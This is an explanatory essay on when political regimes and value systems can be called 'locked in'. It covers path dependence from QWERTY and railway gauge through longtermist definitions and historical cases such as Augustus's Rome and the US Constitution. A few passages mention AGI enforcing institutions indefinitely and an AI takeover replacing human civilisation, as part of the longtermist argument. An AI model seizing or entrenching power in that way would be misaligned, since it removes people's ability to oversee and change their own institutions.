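# Lock-in of political regimes and values: what stability and persistence it requires

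## Where the idea of lock-in comes from and why its conditions matter

In the study of politics and the long-term future, lock-in means that an important feature of society is settled, with high probability, for a very long time. The feature may be a regime, which is the set of rules and power-holders that govern a society, as distinct from any one ruler. It may also be a value system, which is the set of moral and political aims that guide the people or institutions in power.

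Observers have often misjudged which regimes will last. In the early 1980s most Western observers assumed the Soviet Union would last, but by the end of 1991 it had dissolved. In the 1990s, after North Korea had lost its Soviet patron and fallen into famine, many expected it to collapse within a few years, but the Kim family still ruled it three decades later. Anyone who calls a regime locked in therefore needs to say what would make the claim true, as the economists who first used the term also had to do.

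### Keyboards and increasing returns

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computers of the 1980s still had a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had arranged the letters on his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and completed the layout. QWERTY's early hold on the market was weak, with probably not many more than 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars soon removed the original reason for the layout, and some had a more sensible keyboard. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

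David's explanation centers on touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was taught on Remington's keyboard from the start. An office gained more from a typewriter if trained typists could use it, and a typist gained more from training if offices owned the matching machine. Each new QWERTY user thus made QWERTY a little cheaper for the next one. Learning a second layout was expensive for typists, whereas manufacturers could rearrange a machine's keys cheaply, so the machines came to fit the typists. On this account, no law or conspiracy held anyone to QWERTY. David called such a sequence path dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone differently, including accidents.

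The economist Brian Arthur had already modelled the pattern in general terms in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The published article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), used the term "lock-in" in its title. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once between technologies A and B. Half have a taste for A and half for B. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

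Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. With no earlier adopters, an adopter gets a value of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. A technology's value rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. The table shows these values for a newcomer who prefers B.

| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
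| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 30 | 20 | 11 | 12 | B |
| 50 | 20 | 13 | 12 | A |
| 120 | 20 | 20 | 12 | A |

Someone who prefers B changes sides once A leads by more than 20, because a lead of 20 is worth 2 points, exactly the strength of the contrary taste. People who prefer A were choosing it anyway. From then on every newcomer takes A and the lead can only grow. (The same is true of B if B gets far enough ahead.)

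Until that point the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings at coin-tossing, and with an endless supply of adopters it will reach one limit or the other with probability one. If adopters who find the two technologies equally good follow their own taste, then by the standard formulas for random walks, a technology that is seven adopters ahead has a two-in-three chance of winning, and it takes an average of 441 adopters, starting from zero, for one technology to win. An observer who knows everybody's tastes and payoffs can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one.

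The last two rows of the table show that lock-in becomes harder to reverse as more people adopt A. With A at 50 and B at 20, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would persuade the newcomer to choose B. With A at 120, the subsidy would have to exceed 8 points. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once the market has passed the limit, though a large enough subsidy can still reverse the outcome. He also noted that the result depends on benefits that keep growing. If they level off, the two technologies may share the market indefinitely.

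### The objection from switching costs

David thought that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to a rival layout, which August Dvorak had helped to patent in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. If that was right, firms passed up easy gains for decades. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). As Puffert summarises their case, the experiments were dubious, and ergonomic studies give Dvorak's layout an advantage of between 2 and 6 per cent at most.

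Five years later, Liebowitz and Margolis made their general argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They argued that an inferior standard persists only while switching costs more than it gains, because otherwise somebody could profit by organising the switch. They tested this on another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A pays 10 at first and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast and overtakes A after thirty adopters. Arthur assumed that each adopter considers only the current payoff, so everyone chooses A and B never gets started. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that adopters who foresaw the numbers could choose B from the outset, and that an owner of B could subsidise early adopters and recover the money from later ones. If neither happens, then probably nobody knew that B was better, or switching would have cost more than it gained, and they saw no market failure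 in either case.

The objection is strong against the claim that markets get stuck in mistakes people could have known about and fixed, but much weaker against the broader claim that things get stuck. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices constrain later ones, and regard this as commonplace. When the cost of switching exceeds the gain, that is a reason for the existing arrangement to last, whether or not an economist would call the result inefficient. But the objection does imply that lock-in ends once switching becomes cheap enough or the alternative becomes good enough. A forecast that something will last for centuries is therefore partly a forecast of future switching costs, and present costs are weak evidence for those.

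David's history of QWERTY is also better supported than his judgment of the keyboard's quality. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing schools in QWERTY's original success, and Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found evidence that strongly supports path dependence in the layout's development. Puffert's example of railway gauge is perhaps a clearer case of path dependence. George Stephenson took the width of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. None of the original equipment remains in service, but the gauge persists because track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is still in use. A regime may outlive all of its founders in much the same way.

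### From markets to politics and morals

David himself extended the idea from technologies to institutions. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) argued that people in an institution coordinate through shared expectations formed by past experience. He also compared an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lived equipment. An official who obeys orders because other officials are likely to obey is in roughly the same position as a typist who learns QWERTY because offices own QWERTY machines.

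The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis relied on is harder to find in politics, because nobody owns a constitution and can offer it at a loss to its first users. A change that would benefit a society as a whole may also ruin the people who hold office under the existing rules, who often have the power to block it. In their later survey, *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis limited their negative finding to private markets and wrote that less is known elsewhere. Their objection to lock-in is therefore weaker in politics, but the evidence for lock-in is weaker there too.

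Philosophers writing about the long-term future then applied the idea to much longer timescales. Nick Bostrom's essay *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) introduced the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. Because it would have no foreign rivals, it would avoid a threat that has ended many regimes. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), classed a permanent and terrible regime as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, arguing that either would destroy humanity's long-term potential. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) shifted the emphasis to values, and to the danger that one value system might become fixed before people discovered its flaws.

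The meaning of "lock-in" changed somewhat as the term moved from technology to politics. QWERTY could become the standard keyboard layout without anyone intending it, and no single typist could undo that. In many political cases, however, somebody does intend the result and could undo it. MacAskill observes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that rulers who keep shaping a society could always change their minds; the worry is that they won't. Defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave would miss such cases.

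### Why it matters whether effects last

Much of the interest in lock-in comes from longtermism, which Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe as the view that we should be particularly concerned with ensuring that the far future goes well. They defend a stronger thesis, that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. They note that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. A regime that lasts 500 years covers a tenth of the roughly 5,000 years of recorded history, but only 0.25% of those 200,000 years.

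The wash-out objection holds that the effects of present actions fade as later events overtake them. For example, successors may amend a founder's constitution or a conqueror may abolish it, and after enough time the world is about where it would have been anyway. If so, shaping institutions could do a great deal of good for decades or centuries and still have little long-run value. People who accept this objection often make an exception for extinction, because it is irreversible, and conclude that longtermists should work on preventing it rather than on improving the quality of the future.

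MacAskill replies that an effect must meet three requirements to be an exception. It could easily not have happened, we can expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and it foreseeably changes how good we should expect the future to be. He thinks several developments this century could meet these requirements. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, which he believes could enforce a constitution indefinitely. He is not confident that such developments will come, but he is confident that they are likely enough to matter.

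He also questions the exception for extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if all life on Earth died, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would then mainly decide who lives here, and the case for it assumes that the replacements would not be much better than humans. Fear of an AI takeover rests on a similar comparison, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone willing to compare those futures has no obvious reason to refuse to compare two human regimes. His probabilities are guesses, and he is mainly asking sceptics to be consistent, which they could do by dropping the exception and keeping the objection. The argument also does not show that any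 actual regime would last.

The conditions for lock-in matter because they help determine how much priority to give to influencing which state of society comes about. If a state would persist through a large part of the future, influencing whether it comes about might matter more than almost anything else that people now do. But the same effort would bring only a few decades or centuries of benefit if the state merely seemed that durable. That benefit may be well worth having, but it would not justify such high priority.

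### Stability and persistence

Claims about lock-in tend to conflate stability and persistence, although a state can have either without the other. Stability is a state's capacity to withstand a specified set of disturbances or to return after them. Persistence is how long the state lasts. A candle in a storm lantern is stable against wind and rain but burns out by morning. A house of cards in a locked room may stand for years, even though opening a window would knock it down.

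A regime's ability to withstand challenges is different from how long it lasts. An interim government with wide support and a loyal army might survive any plot against it and still hand over power on the scheduled date. A weak monarchy may last for generations because no neighbour wants its territory and no faction at home has tried to take the throne. Its long survival reflects the disturbances it happened to face, and is little evidence of how it would fare against a serious challenger.

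## Rival definitions of lock-in

Writers disagree about what makes a regime locked in. Some say that nobody can change it, others that it will very probably last, and others that its arrival settled a question that had been open until then. A world dictatorship that never ends would count as locked in on any of these definitions, but a less extreme regime may meet one and not another.

### Almost impossible to change

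Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes every existential catastrophe as a way of getting locked into a bad set of futures, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. He defines key aspects of civilisation's future as locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". The topic page *Value lock-in* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines locked-in values more strictly, as those that "can no longer be altered".

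Under this ability definition, a feature is locked in only if it is a key one and nobody has a realistic way to change it. "Nobody" is ambiguous, because a single farmer cannot change any regime but all of a regime's subjects acting together could change almost any. Whether a regime is locked in therefore depends on whose options count, and on whether an option counts if a million people would have to use it at once.

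Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject the ability definition for this reason in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They add that the problem is especially awkward for beings created to dislike certain changes. Suppose a government could design its citizens to be loyal, so that all of them were physically able to vote it out but none would ever want to. Whether they could change the regime depends on whether someone who could never want to do a thing is able to do it. Philosophers have argued about that for centuries, and a forecast shouldn't depend on the answer.

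Ord's own classification includes a similar case, the "desired dystopia", in which people want the world they have, although it falls far short of what they could have achieved. Nobody is stopping them from changing it. That world is locked in only if "almost impossible to change" means "almost certain not to change", which makes the definition about probability rather than ability.

### Very probable for a very long time

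Under the duration definition, which Finnveden gave in an interview with the newsletter Future Matters, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky had earlier used the term in much the same way on his blog Cold Takes, to mean that key things about society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". He called the opposite dynamism, where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia, so even a dynasty that ruled for 3,000 years would count as dynamism.

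To apply the definition, one must specify a property, a probability and a length of time. The definition does not depend on why the property lasts, so a ruler who could change course but will not is no longer a problem for it.

There is also a version for measurement. Choose a variable x, a starting date t₁ and a much later date t₂, and set error bounds around the starting value of x. Then x is locked in over that period if every measurement of it falls within the bounds. The bounds are there because nothing stays exactly the same. (The Great Pyramid still stands after about 4,500 years, but it has lost most of its outer casing.)

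The two versions can classify the same regime differently. A weak monarchy that survives for centuries because no neighbour happens to attack is locked in under the measurement version, since the record shows no change. It is not locked in under Finnveden's version, because its survival was never very probable. The measurement version also cannot be applied until t₂, so it is useful to historians but not to anyone deciding what to do now.

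MacAskill considers a definition of this type in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, and suggests in a footnote modelling it with a Markov process, in which a system moves between states at each step with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Lock-in would then mean entering an absorbing state, which the system has zero probability of leaving. If the definition uses "very probably" instead of "certainly", lock-in would mean entering a state with a tiny chance of exit.

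He thinks this definition can be too narrow or too broad. If a society always moves from boom to bust and from bust to boom, neither state is absorbing, because the society leaves it at the next step. Yet the society can never escape the cycle, so it seems natural to call it locked in. The definition can cover this case if a region containing several states counts as the thing that persists. But if the region is large enough, almost anything persists. A free and pleasant society that lasted for thousands of years would stay within the region "free and pleasant" however much its laws, beliefs and ways of life changed, and few people would call it locked in. Whether a society meets the definition therefore depends on how finely one describes its state.

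### From an open question to a settled one

In *AGI and Lock-in*, a feature that very probably lasts for a very long time is "very stable", and the authors keep "lock-in" for something else. They apply it to features of humanity's long-term future that are at least somewhat important. Such a feature is locked in at a particular time if it meets two conditions:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
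- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly lower, and in particular far fewer possibilities have non-trivial probabilities.

On this definition, lock-in is an event, and nothing has to stay the same after it. In one example from the Forethought paper, many independent groups send waves of space colonists in different directions, after which nobody can ever again coordinate them all. The colonies may go on changing for as long as they exist, but it is settled that no single authority will govern them.

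Global value lock-in is a special case of the uncertainty definition. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt values from outside it. This is closer to the duration definition, because the actors must already hold values from the subset and be likely to stay within it. The subset may contain more than one value system, so two empires with permanently opposed ideals could meet the condition together. The term also covers lock-in that eventually ends, for instance when aliens arrive after a billion years, provided that the values last for at least millions of years and greatly affect how good the long-run future is.

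The definition does not specify how to measure a reduction in uncertainty, but the standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For example, suppose ten value systems might prevail in the long run.

| Probabilities of the ten value systems | Entropy in bits |
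|---|---|
| 10% each | 3.32 |
| One at 55%, nine at 5% each | 2.42 |
| Two at 50% each, eight at zero | 1.00 |
| One at 91%, nine at 1% each | 0.72 |
| One at 99.1%, nine at 0.1% each | 0.10 |

Moving from the first row to the row with one system at 91% removes 2.60 bits, or 78% of the uncertainty, which looks like a significant reduction. The 27% reduction from raising one system to 55% is perhaps significant too, and someone worried about a permanent tyranny might not consider the matter settled even at 91%. The definition uses words like "notable" and "significantly" but gives no number at which lock-in begins, so any threshold has to depend on why someone is asking.

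Counting the remaining possibilities doesn't supply one either. If one system has a probability of 91% and nine others have 1% each, the number of possibilities with non-trivial probabilities is one with a cut-off of 2%, but ten with a cut-off of 0.5%. If two systems have 50% each, the number has fallen from ten to two under either cut-off, but the entropy is higher than in the 91% case and nobody could say which of the two will win.

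The definition also requires a particular time at which lock-in happens, and there may not be one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a dominant group might first secure its position for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for a few centuries, and decide only gradually which values to lock in. If the uncertainty falls by a tenth of a bit per decade, losing the 2.60 bits takes 260 years, and the change is significant over the whole period but not in any single decade. In such cases it is better to say that lock-in happened over a period than to look for a single moment.

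### Whose uncertainty counts

People become less uncertain about the future whenever they learn something. If lock-in meant a fall in anyone's uncertainty, a regime could become locked in because a historian read its secret archives, and stop being locked in if that knowledge were lost.

To avoid this, the Forethought paper uses what it calls pseudo-objective probability, which is the probability that a hypothetical, hyper-informed observer would give after watching the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. The observer still treats effectively unpredictable processes as random, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. This is meant to lie between purely subjective and fully objective probability. Purely subjective probability would make lock-in depend on what somebody happens to know. Fully objective probability might be no more useful, because if the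 laws of physics fix everything in advance, every outcome has a probability of zero or one and the whole future was locked in from the start.

An ordinary observer might give each of two institutions a 50% chance of lasting a million years. The first either has a sound design, in which case it will almost certainly last, or has a fatal flaw, but the ordinary observer can't tell which. The hyper-informed observer can, and gives it a chance close to 100% or close to zero. The second will survive or fall according to the character of an heir who has not been conceived, so even the hyper-informed observer gives it a 50% chance. For the ordinary observer, then, the first institution has a 50% chance of being locked in already, while the second is definitely not locked in yet.

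Whether a state is locked in therefore does not depend on how confident people are that it will last. If the first institution has a sound design, it is locked in however much its subjects doubt it. Some Western observers in the early 1980s expected the Soviet Union to last, but their confidence did not lock it in. This definition is hard to apply because nobody has seen millions of civilisations. Anyone who calls a regime locked in is estimating what the hyper-informed observer would say, and they may be very confident whether the estimate is good or bad.

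Whether the question was once open, as this definition requires, also depends on what the imagined observer knows. Suppose moral reflection eventually leads every civilisation to the same values. An observer who has watched this happen millions of times was never uncertain about the outcome, so no lock-in takes place, even if the values last for a trillion years. Under the duration definition, the same values would be locked in.

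### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill regards the uncertainty definition as the best he knows, but argues that it amounts to a large degree of predictable path dependence, with no clear line between lock-in and lesser cases. He therefore centres his Forethought essay on "persistent path-dependence", which applies to effects, not states. An effect qualifies if it meets the three requirements for an exception to the wash-out objection. MacAskill elsewhere calls these requirements contingency, persistence (lasting, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime) and significance. In a footnote to the essay, he says that the term "lock-in" confused people while he was drafting, and that it may lead them to underestimate how much they can achieve by changing the course of the future. He uses it only as a simplification for large amounts of path dependence.

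The phrase "in expectation" makes the persistence condition weaker than it looks. Suppose that civilisation will last another 200,000 years, and that a new constitution has a 10% chance of lasting just as long but will otherwise vanish within a century. Its expected duration is just over 20,000 years, a tenth of the total, which is arguably a meaningful fraction. On the duration definition it is far from locked in, because it has a 90% chance of being gone within a century. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the constitution is likely to fail but may still be worth a lot of effort to get right.

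The significance condition separates MacAskill's concept from the uncertainty definition more than he suggests. His example is a contest between the United States and China to become the dominant world power, after which the winner's system of government keeps changing dramatically. We can apply this to the earlier example of ten value systems at 10% each, assuming that five are good and five are bad. If one side wins, each good system rises to 15% and each bad one falls to 5%; if the other side wins, the reverse happens. Either victory lowers the entropy only from 3.32 bits to 3.13 and leaves all ten systems possible, so it is a very small change under the uncertainty definition. But it moves the chance of a good future from 50% to either 75% or 25%, and few things that anyone could influence would matter more.

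An effect can also reduce uncertainty without being significant. A treaty that fixed the world's calendar for a million years would settle an open question but make almost no difference to how well anyone's life went.

This focus on value has a drawback. Two historians could agree on every fact about a permanent state church, including how likely it was to last, and still disagree about whether its foundation was a case of persistent path-dependence, because one thinks religion makes a great difference to how good a society is and the other thinks it makes none. Under the duration definition, they would disagree only if they differed over whether the church was important enough to count.

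### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the four definitions to seven cases, on the assumption that each condition lasts for a very long time and was not inevitable, and that all of them except the pyramids affect how good the future is.

| Case | Ability | Duration | Reduced uncertainty | Persistent path-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler who could change course but never will | No, because the ruler can | Yes | Yes | Yes |
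| A population designed to endorse its regime | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent boom-and-bust cycle | Yes, if nobody can stop it | Only for the cycle as a whole | Yes | Yes |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less than it seems |
| A contest whose winner shapes a still-changing future | No | No | Only if it rules out most outcomes | Yes |
| A reflective society, open to argument but unlikely to change its mind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
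| The pyramids | No | Yes, unless the property must be important | No | No |

The definitions come closest to agreeing on extinction, the standard example of an irreversible event. Its entry in the last column reflects MacAskill's view that another species or an alien civilisation might take humanity's place. If he is right that each has about an even chance of doing so, and the two chances are independent, the probability that neither does is a quarter. If a replacement civilisation would also be just as good as a human one, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if the alternative were an empty cosmos. The Forethought essay gives this figure as an illustration. Human extinction would still be permanent, but its effect on the long-run future would depend on what, if anything, replaced humanity.

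Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede in their Forethought paper that their definition does not distinguish between someone who rashly fixes a best guess about how society should be and a reflective society that has considered its values at length and would still listen to objections. The duration definition has the same fault, because in both cases the values will very probably last. Only the ability definition separates the two, which is a point in its favour, although it has difficulty with the case of loyal citizens.

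The missing information is what would make each society change. If someone found a decisive argument against its values, the reflective society would give them up, but the society living under a rash ruler's fixed constitution would not. The paper that gives the uncertainty definition makes this distinction outside the definition itself. It says that an institution may be stable in the face of some things and not others, and that it could be good to have one that could change only through a few processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Those exceptions determine whether a long-lasting state traps its people or reflects their considered judgment, and its probability of lasting is the same in both cases.

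The table includes the pyramids because the duration definition doesn't require a locked-in property to be important. The pyramids have outlasted every dynasty that ruled Egypt, but nobody worries about their persistence. Without an importance requirement, a search for locked-in features would mostly find durable structures like these.

### Hanson's objection to the term

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review published on his blog Overcoming Bias the day *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, the economist Robin Hanson objected to MacAskill's earlier use of "value lock-in". He took the term to mean a future point when the values that control actions stop changing, and argued that MacAskill had mixed up two very different ways of getting there. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops anyone from deviating. In the other, many evolving groups compete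 in a stable environment, without any of them taking over, until the values best at surviving and spreading, which Hanson calls the most "fit", become the most common.

This criticism of the definition has limited force, because one word can cover a condition with several causes, and on the duration definition the two processes might produce exactly the same result. Karnofsky (2021) had already distinguished them in *Weak point in "most important century"*, which divides long-run futures into full discretionary lock-in, predictable competitive dynamics and true dynamism. The first two correspond roughly to Hanson's pair.

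The objection is more serious under the definitions that require the outcome to have been open. If competition always selects the same fit values, whatever the starting point, a well-informed observer could have predicted them from the start. Their success would then neither reduce uncertainty nor be path dependent. *AGI and Lock-in* lists the claim that Darwinian pressures will drive intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness among the views on which the future is already basically determined. Competition produces lock-in under these definitions only if early accidents affect which values win. MacAskill believes they do, since he thinks many moral changes in history were contingent and a dominant culture tends to entrench itself. His use of one term for both processes is therefore defensible, but it depends on a claim about cultural evolution that one could reject while accepting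 everything he says about takeovers.

Hanson's strongest point is that the remedies for takeover and for competition between values can conflict. Dispersing power makes a takeover less likely, but slowing competition between values requires an authority strong enough to restrain the competitors, and such an authority is well placed to take over. Hanson thinks values would converge a lot faster under central bodies like this than under open competition, and he complains in Overcoming Bias that MacAskill does not consider the danger. MacAskill had recognized part of it in his book, which describes a "lock-in paradox" in which society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. But describing the paradox doesn't show which risk is larger, and a policy against "lock-in" in general could easily reduce one while increasing the other, so anyone proposing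 such a policy should say which process they mean.

Hanson also doubts that any power could last forever, because he expects rival aliens to arrive in roughly a billion years. His objection applies to very little besides the word "forever", since a regime that lasted for a billion years would be locked in on all the definitions except a strict reading of the EA Forum's.

### Which definition to use

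The ability definition suits questions about what people living under a regime can do. For example, someone drafting a constitution may want to know whether the amendment rules leave a later majority any way out, even if that majority probably won't want one. The uncertainty definition is more useful for identifying the treaty or conquest that decided the long-run outcome, because it allows a decision to come long before its results are visible. MacAskill's persistent path-dependence is designed for choosing what to work on, and it is the only one of the four definitions that includes how much better or worse the future would be.

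Claims that a particular regime or value system is here to stay are usually claims about duration. Historical evidence bears most directly on this kind of claim, because historians can often date when a regime began and ended. To be useful for such claims, the duration definition needs two more conditions: the property must be important, which excludes the pyramids, and its survival must have been probable, which excludes a monarchy that survived by luck. The person making the claim still has to specify which property is supposed to last.

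## What has to stay the same

Britain's system of government has lasted for centuries if "system" means having a monarch, but for less than one century if it means women voting on the same terms as men. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, defines the term as some feature of the world becoming stable for a long time, and concedes that this is "a bit vague". Most of the vagueness is in the words "some feature". Anyone who claims lock-in has to specify the feature, how detailed its description is, and whether the claim covers one country or the whole world.

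### How much detail

Greaves and MacAskill picture history as a path through S, the set of all exact states the world could be in at a single moment. A persistent state is a subset of S in which the world, once inside, will stay for an extremely long time in expectation. The states in which Britain is a monarchy form an enormous subset, because they can differ in who the monarch is, what the laws are and the details of people's daily lives.

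If one subset lies inside another, the world is outside the smaller one whenever it is outside the larger one. A vaguer description therefore lasts at least as long as a more detailed one, and usually longer. The extremes are S itself, which the world never leaves, and a single exact state, which it leaves almost at once. Each row of the table adds a condition to the rows above it.

| Description | True without a break since | Years by 2026 |
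|---|---|---|
| England has some government | 927 or earlier | About 1,100 |
| It also has a monarch | 1660 | 366 |
| The monarch also needs Parliament's consent to raise taxes or suspend laws | 1689 | 337 |
| Women also vote on the same terms as men | 1928 | 98 |
| Charles III is also the monarch | 2022 | 4 |

The rule that applies to these ages also applies to forecasts, because adding a condition to a description can never raise the chance that it will still be true in 2126.

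We can't say whether something has survived until we specify what it is. *Persistence and modality* (Mackie 2018) starts from the plausible idea that the changes a thing can survive depend on what kind of thing it is. When Parliament abolished the monarchy in 1649, England survived as a country but not as a kingdom, and there is no further fact about whether England "really" survived.

People can rescue almost any failed forecast by describing more vaguely what was supposed to last. A Roman who predicted in 50 BC that the Republic would last could have defended the forecast sixty years later by pointing out that consuls still took office every January. A critic can also unfairly claim that a forecast failed, by treating every amended statute as the end of a regime. Forecasters should therefore define what is supposed to last, and what would count as its end, before looking at the outcome.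 For example, someone who forecasts that a monarchy will last should say in advance whether an eleven-year republic followed by a restoration would prove the forecast wrong.

That stops people from changing which feature they mean, but they can still choose a useless one. "Some government will exist in the year 3000" is definite, but we learn almost nothing from it about what life will be like. So the feature must also matter to how the future goes. Greaves and MacAskill include this condition in their argument by requiring persistent states that differ significantly in value.

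How much a feature seems to matter depends on how specifically it is described. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) treat a feature's value as its significance, meaning its average value per unit of time, multiplied by its persistence. They count almost anything as a feature, including a headache and the future existence of civilisation. Suppose that a country will hold elections for 1,000 years, but that they will be honest only for the first 200, and that each year is worth 10 units with honest elections and −5 with rigged ones. The feature "holds elections" then has a persistence of 1,000 years and a significance of −2, for a total of −2,000. The feature "voters can remove the government" has a persistence of 200 years and a significance of 10, for a total of +2,000. A reformer who protected the holding of elections because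 the first 200 years went well would be protecting the wrong feature.

This suggests a rough rule for choosing the level of detail, which is to keep dividing a description until its parts no longer differ much in how good they are. "Holds elections" needs dividing, but there is no need to specify the colour of the ballot papers. People with different values will divide descriptions differently, but they will at least be able to see where they disagree.

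### The layers of a regime

Karnofsky's account of lock-in covers rulers and ideologies, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds institutional arrangements. Each can last while the others change, so it helps to separate five layers.

| Layer | What stays the same | A change that left much of the rest in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | The person at the top | Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in North Korea in 2011 |
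| Ruling group | The family, party or class that supplies the rulers | Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in 1945 |
| Formal rules | Laws, offices and procedures | China adopted a new constitution in 1982 under the same party |
| Actual distribution of power | Who can get decisions made or blocked | Augustus took control of Rome but kept its offices |
| Values | The aims that guide those in power | China's Communist Party turned from class struggle to economic growth after 1978 |

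A regime, meaning the rules and power-holders that govern a society, includes three of these layers: the ruling group, the formal rules and the distribution of power. The claim that a regime survived may therefore be true of one layer but not another.

In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill concentrates on values, including values that specify how they should themselves be revised. He thinks their persistence matters much more than whether a particular person or regime lasts. This seems right about individual rulers, since a like-minded successor may change very little. But values shape the long-run future only if the people who hold them also keep power and act on them. A persecuted sect can keep its doctrines intact for centuries while everyone around it lives by other rules.

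Values can also change while the ruler stays the same. MacAskill grants that a world dictator might later hand over power or reflect at length on what to do with it, though he thinks dictatorship makes such reflection less likely because a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. Sometimes one layer lasts only because another changes. For example, a party that wants above all to stay in power may have to abandon its economic doctrine.

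### When the form lasts and the substance changes

In 27 BC Octavian, the victor in Rome's civil wars, formally returned the state to the Senate and people, and the Senate gave him the name Augustus. Consuls, praetors and tribunes continued to take office. In 23 BC he gave up the consulship, which he had been holding every year, and received the powers of a tribune without the office and a military command that outranked those of other governors. In the *Res Gestae*, his own account of his career, Augustus claimed that he surpassed everyone in influence but had no more official power than his colleagues in each office. Cassius Dio, a senator who wrote a history of Rome some two centuries later, dated the monarchy from this settlement.

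Augustus's claim was roughly true of each office on its own, but nobody else combined so many powers or had as much control over the army. The ruling group also changed. Ronald Syme argued in *The Roman Revolution* (1939) that Augustus's supporters, many of them from the towns of Italy, displaced much of the old nobility. Yet private citizens continued to serve as consuls until AD 541. If we define the Republic by its offices, it lasted more than 500 years after Augustus took over, even though it had already ended in terms of who could make decisions.

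Power in England moved away from the Crown. Charles I governed without Parliament from 1629 to 1640. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the monarch from suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill, in 1708. In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot listed only three rights of the monarch: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Formally, the king still appoints the prime minister, and no bill becomes law without his assent.

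No single date marks the end of royal government in England, so someone who compared each year with the year before might have reported "no important change" for most of two centuries. Each year has to be compared with the starting point instead, which is why the measurement version of the duration definition sets its error bounds around the starting value.

In the United States, judges have changed the effect of constitutional clauses without any change to the words. The Fourteenth Amendment has guaranteed "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the Supreme Court let Louisiana segregate its railway carriages, but in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it held that segregated public schools violated the guarantee. The Court also ruled in 1918 that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not allow it to ban trade in the products of child labour,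 and reversed itself in 1941.

More specific wording leaves judges less room for interpretation. Every US state still has two senators, as in 1789, but the rule now distributes power differently. The most populous state had about 13 times as many people as the least populous in 1790, and about 69 times as many in 2020, so a voter in the smallest state now has much more weight in Senate elections, relative to a voter in the largest, than in 1790.

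MacAskill suggests that the American founders might turn out to have influenced the very long-run future. By his account, they put liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have persisted "in modified but recognisable form" for over 250 years, though the Constitution took effect only in 1789. If the United States were the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and then founded AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have steered the future in a direction they would have preferred.

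Whether values remain "recognisable" depends on how much detail we use to describe them. The belief that people have rights against their government has lasted, but the founders' view of who has those rights has not. The original Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in the House. That difference is too important to leave out of a description of their values. MacAskill's suggestion is more plausible as a claim about broad liberal ideas, since a future with some version of them may be very different from one with none.

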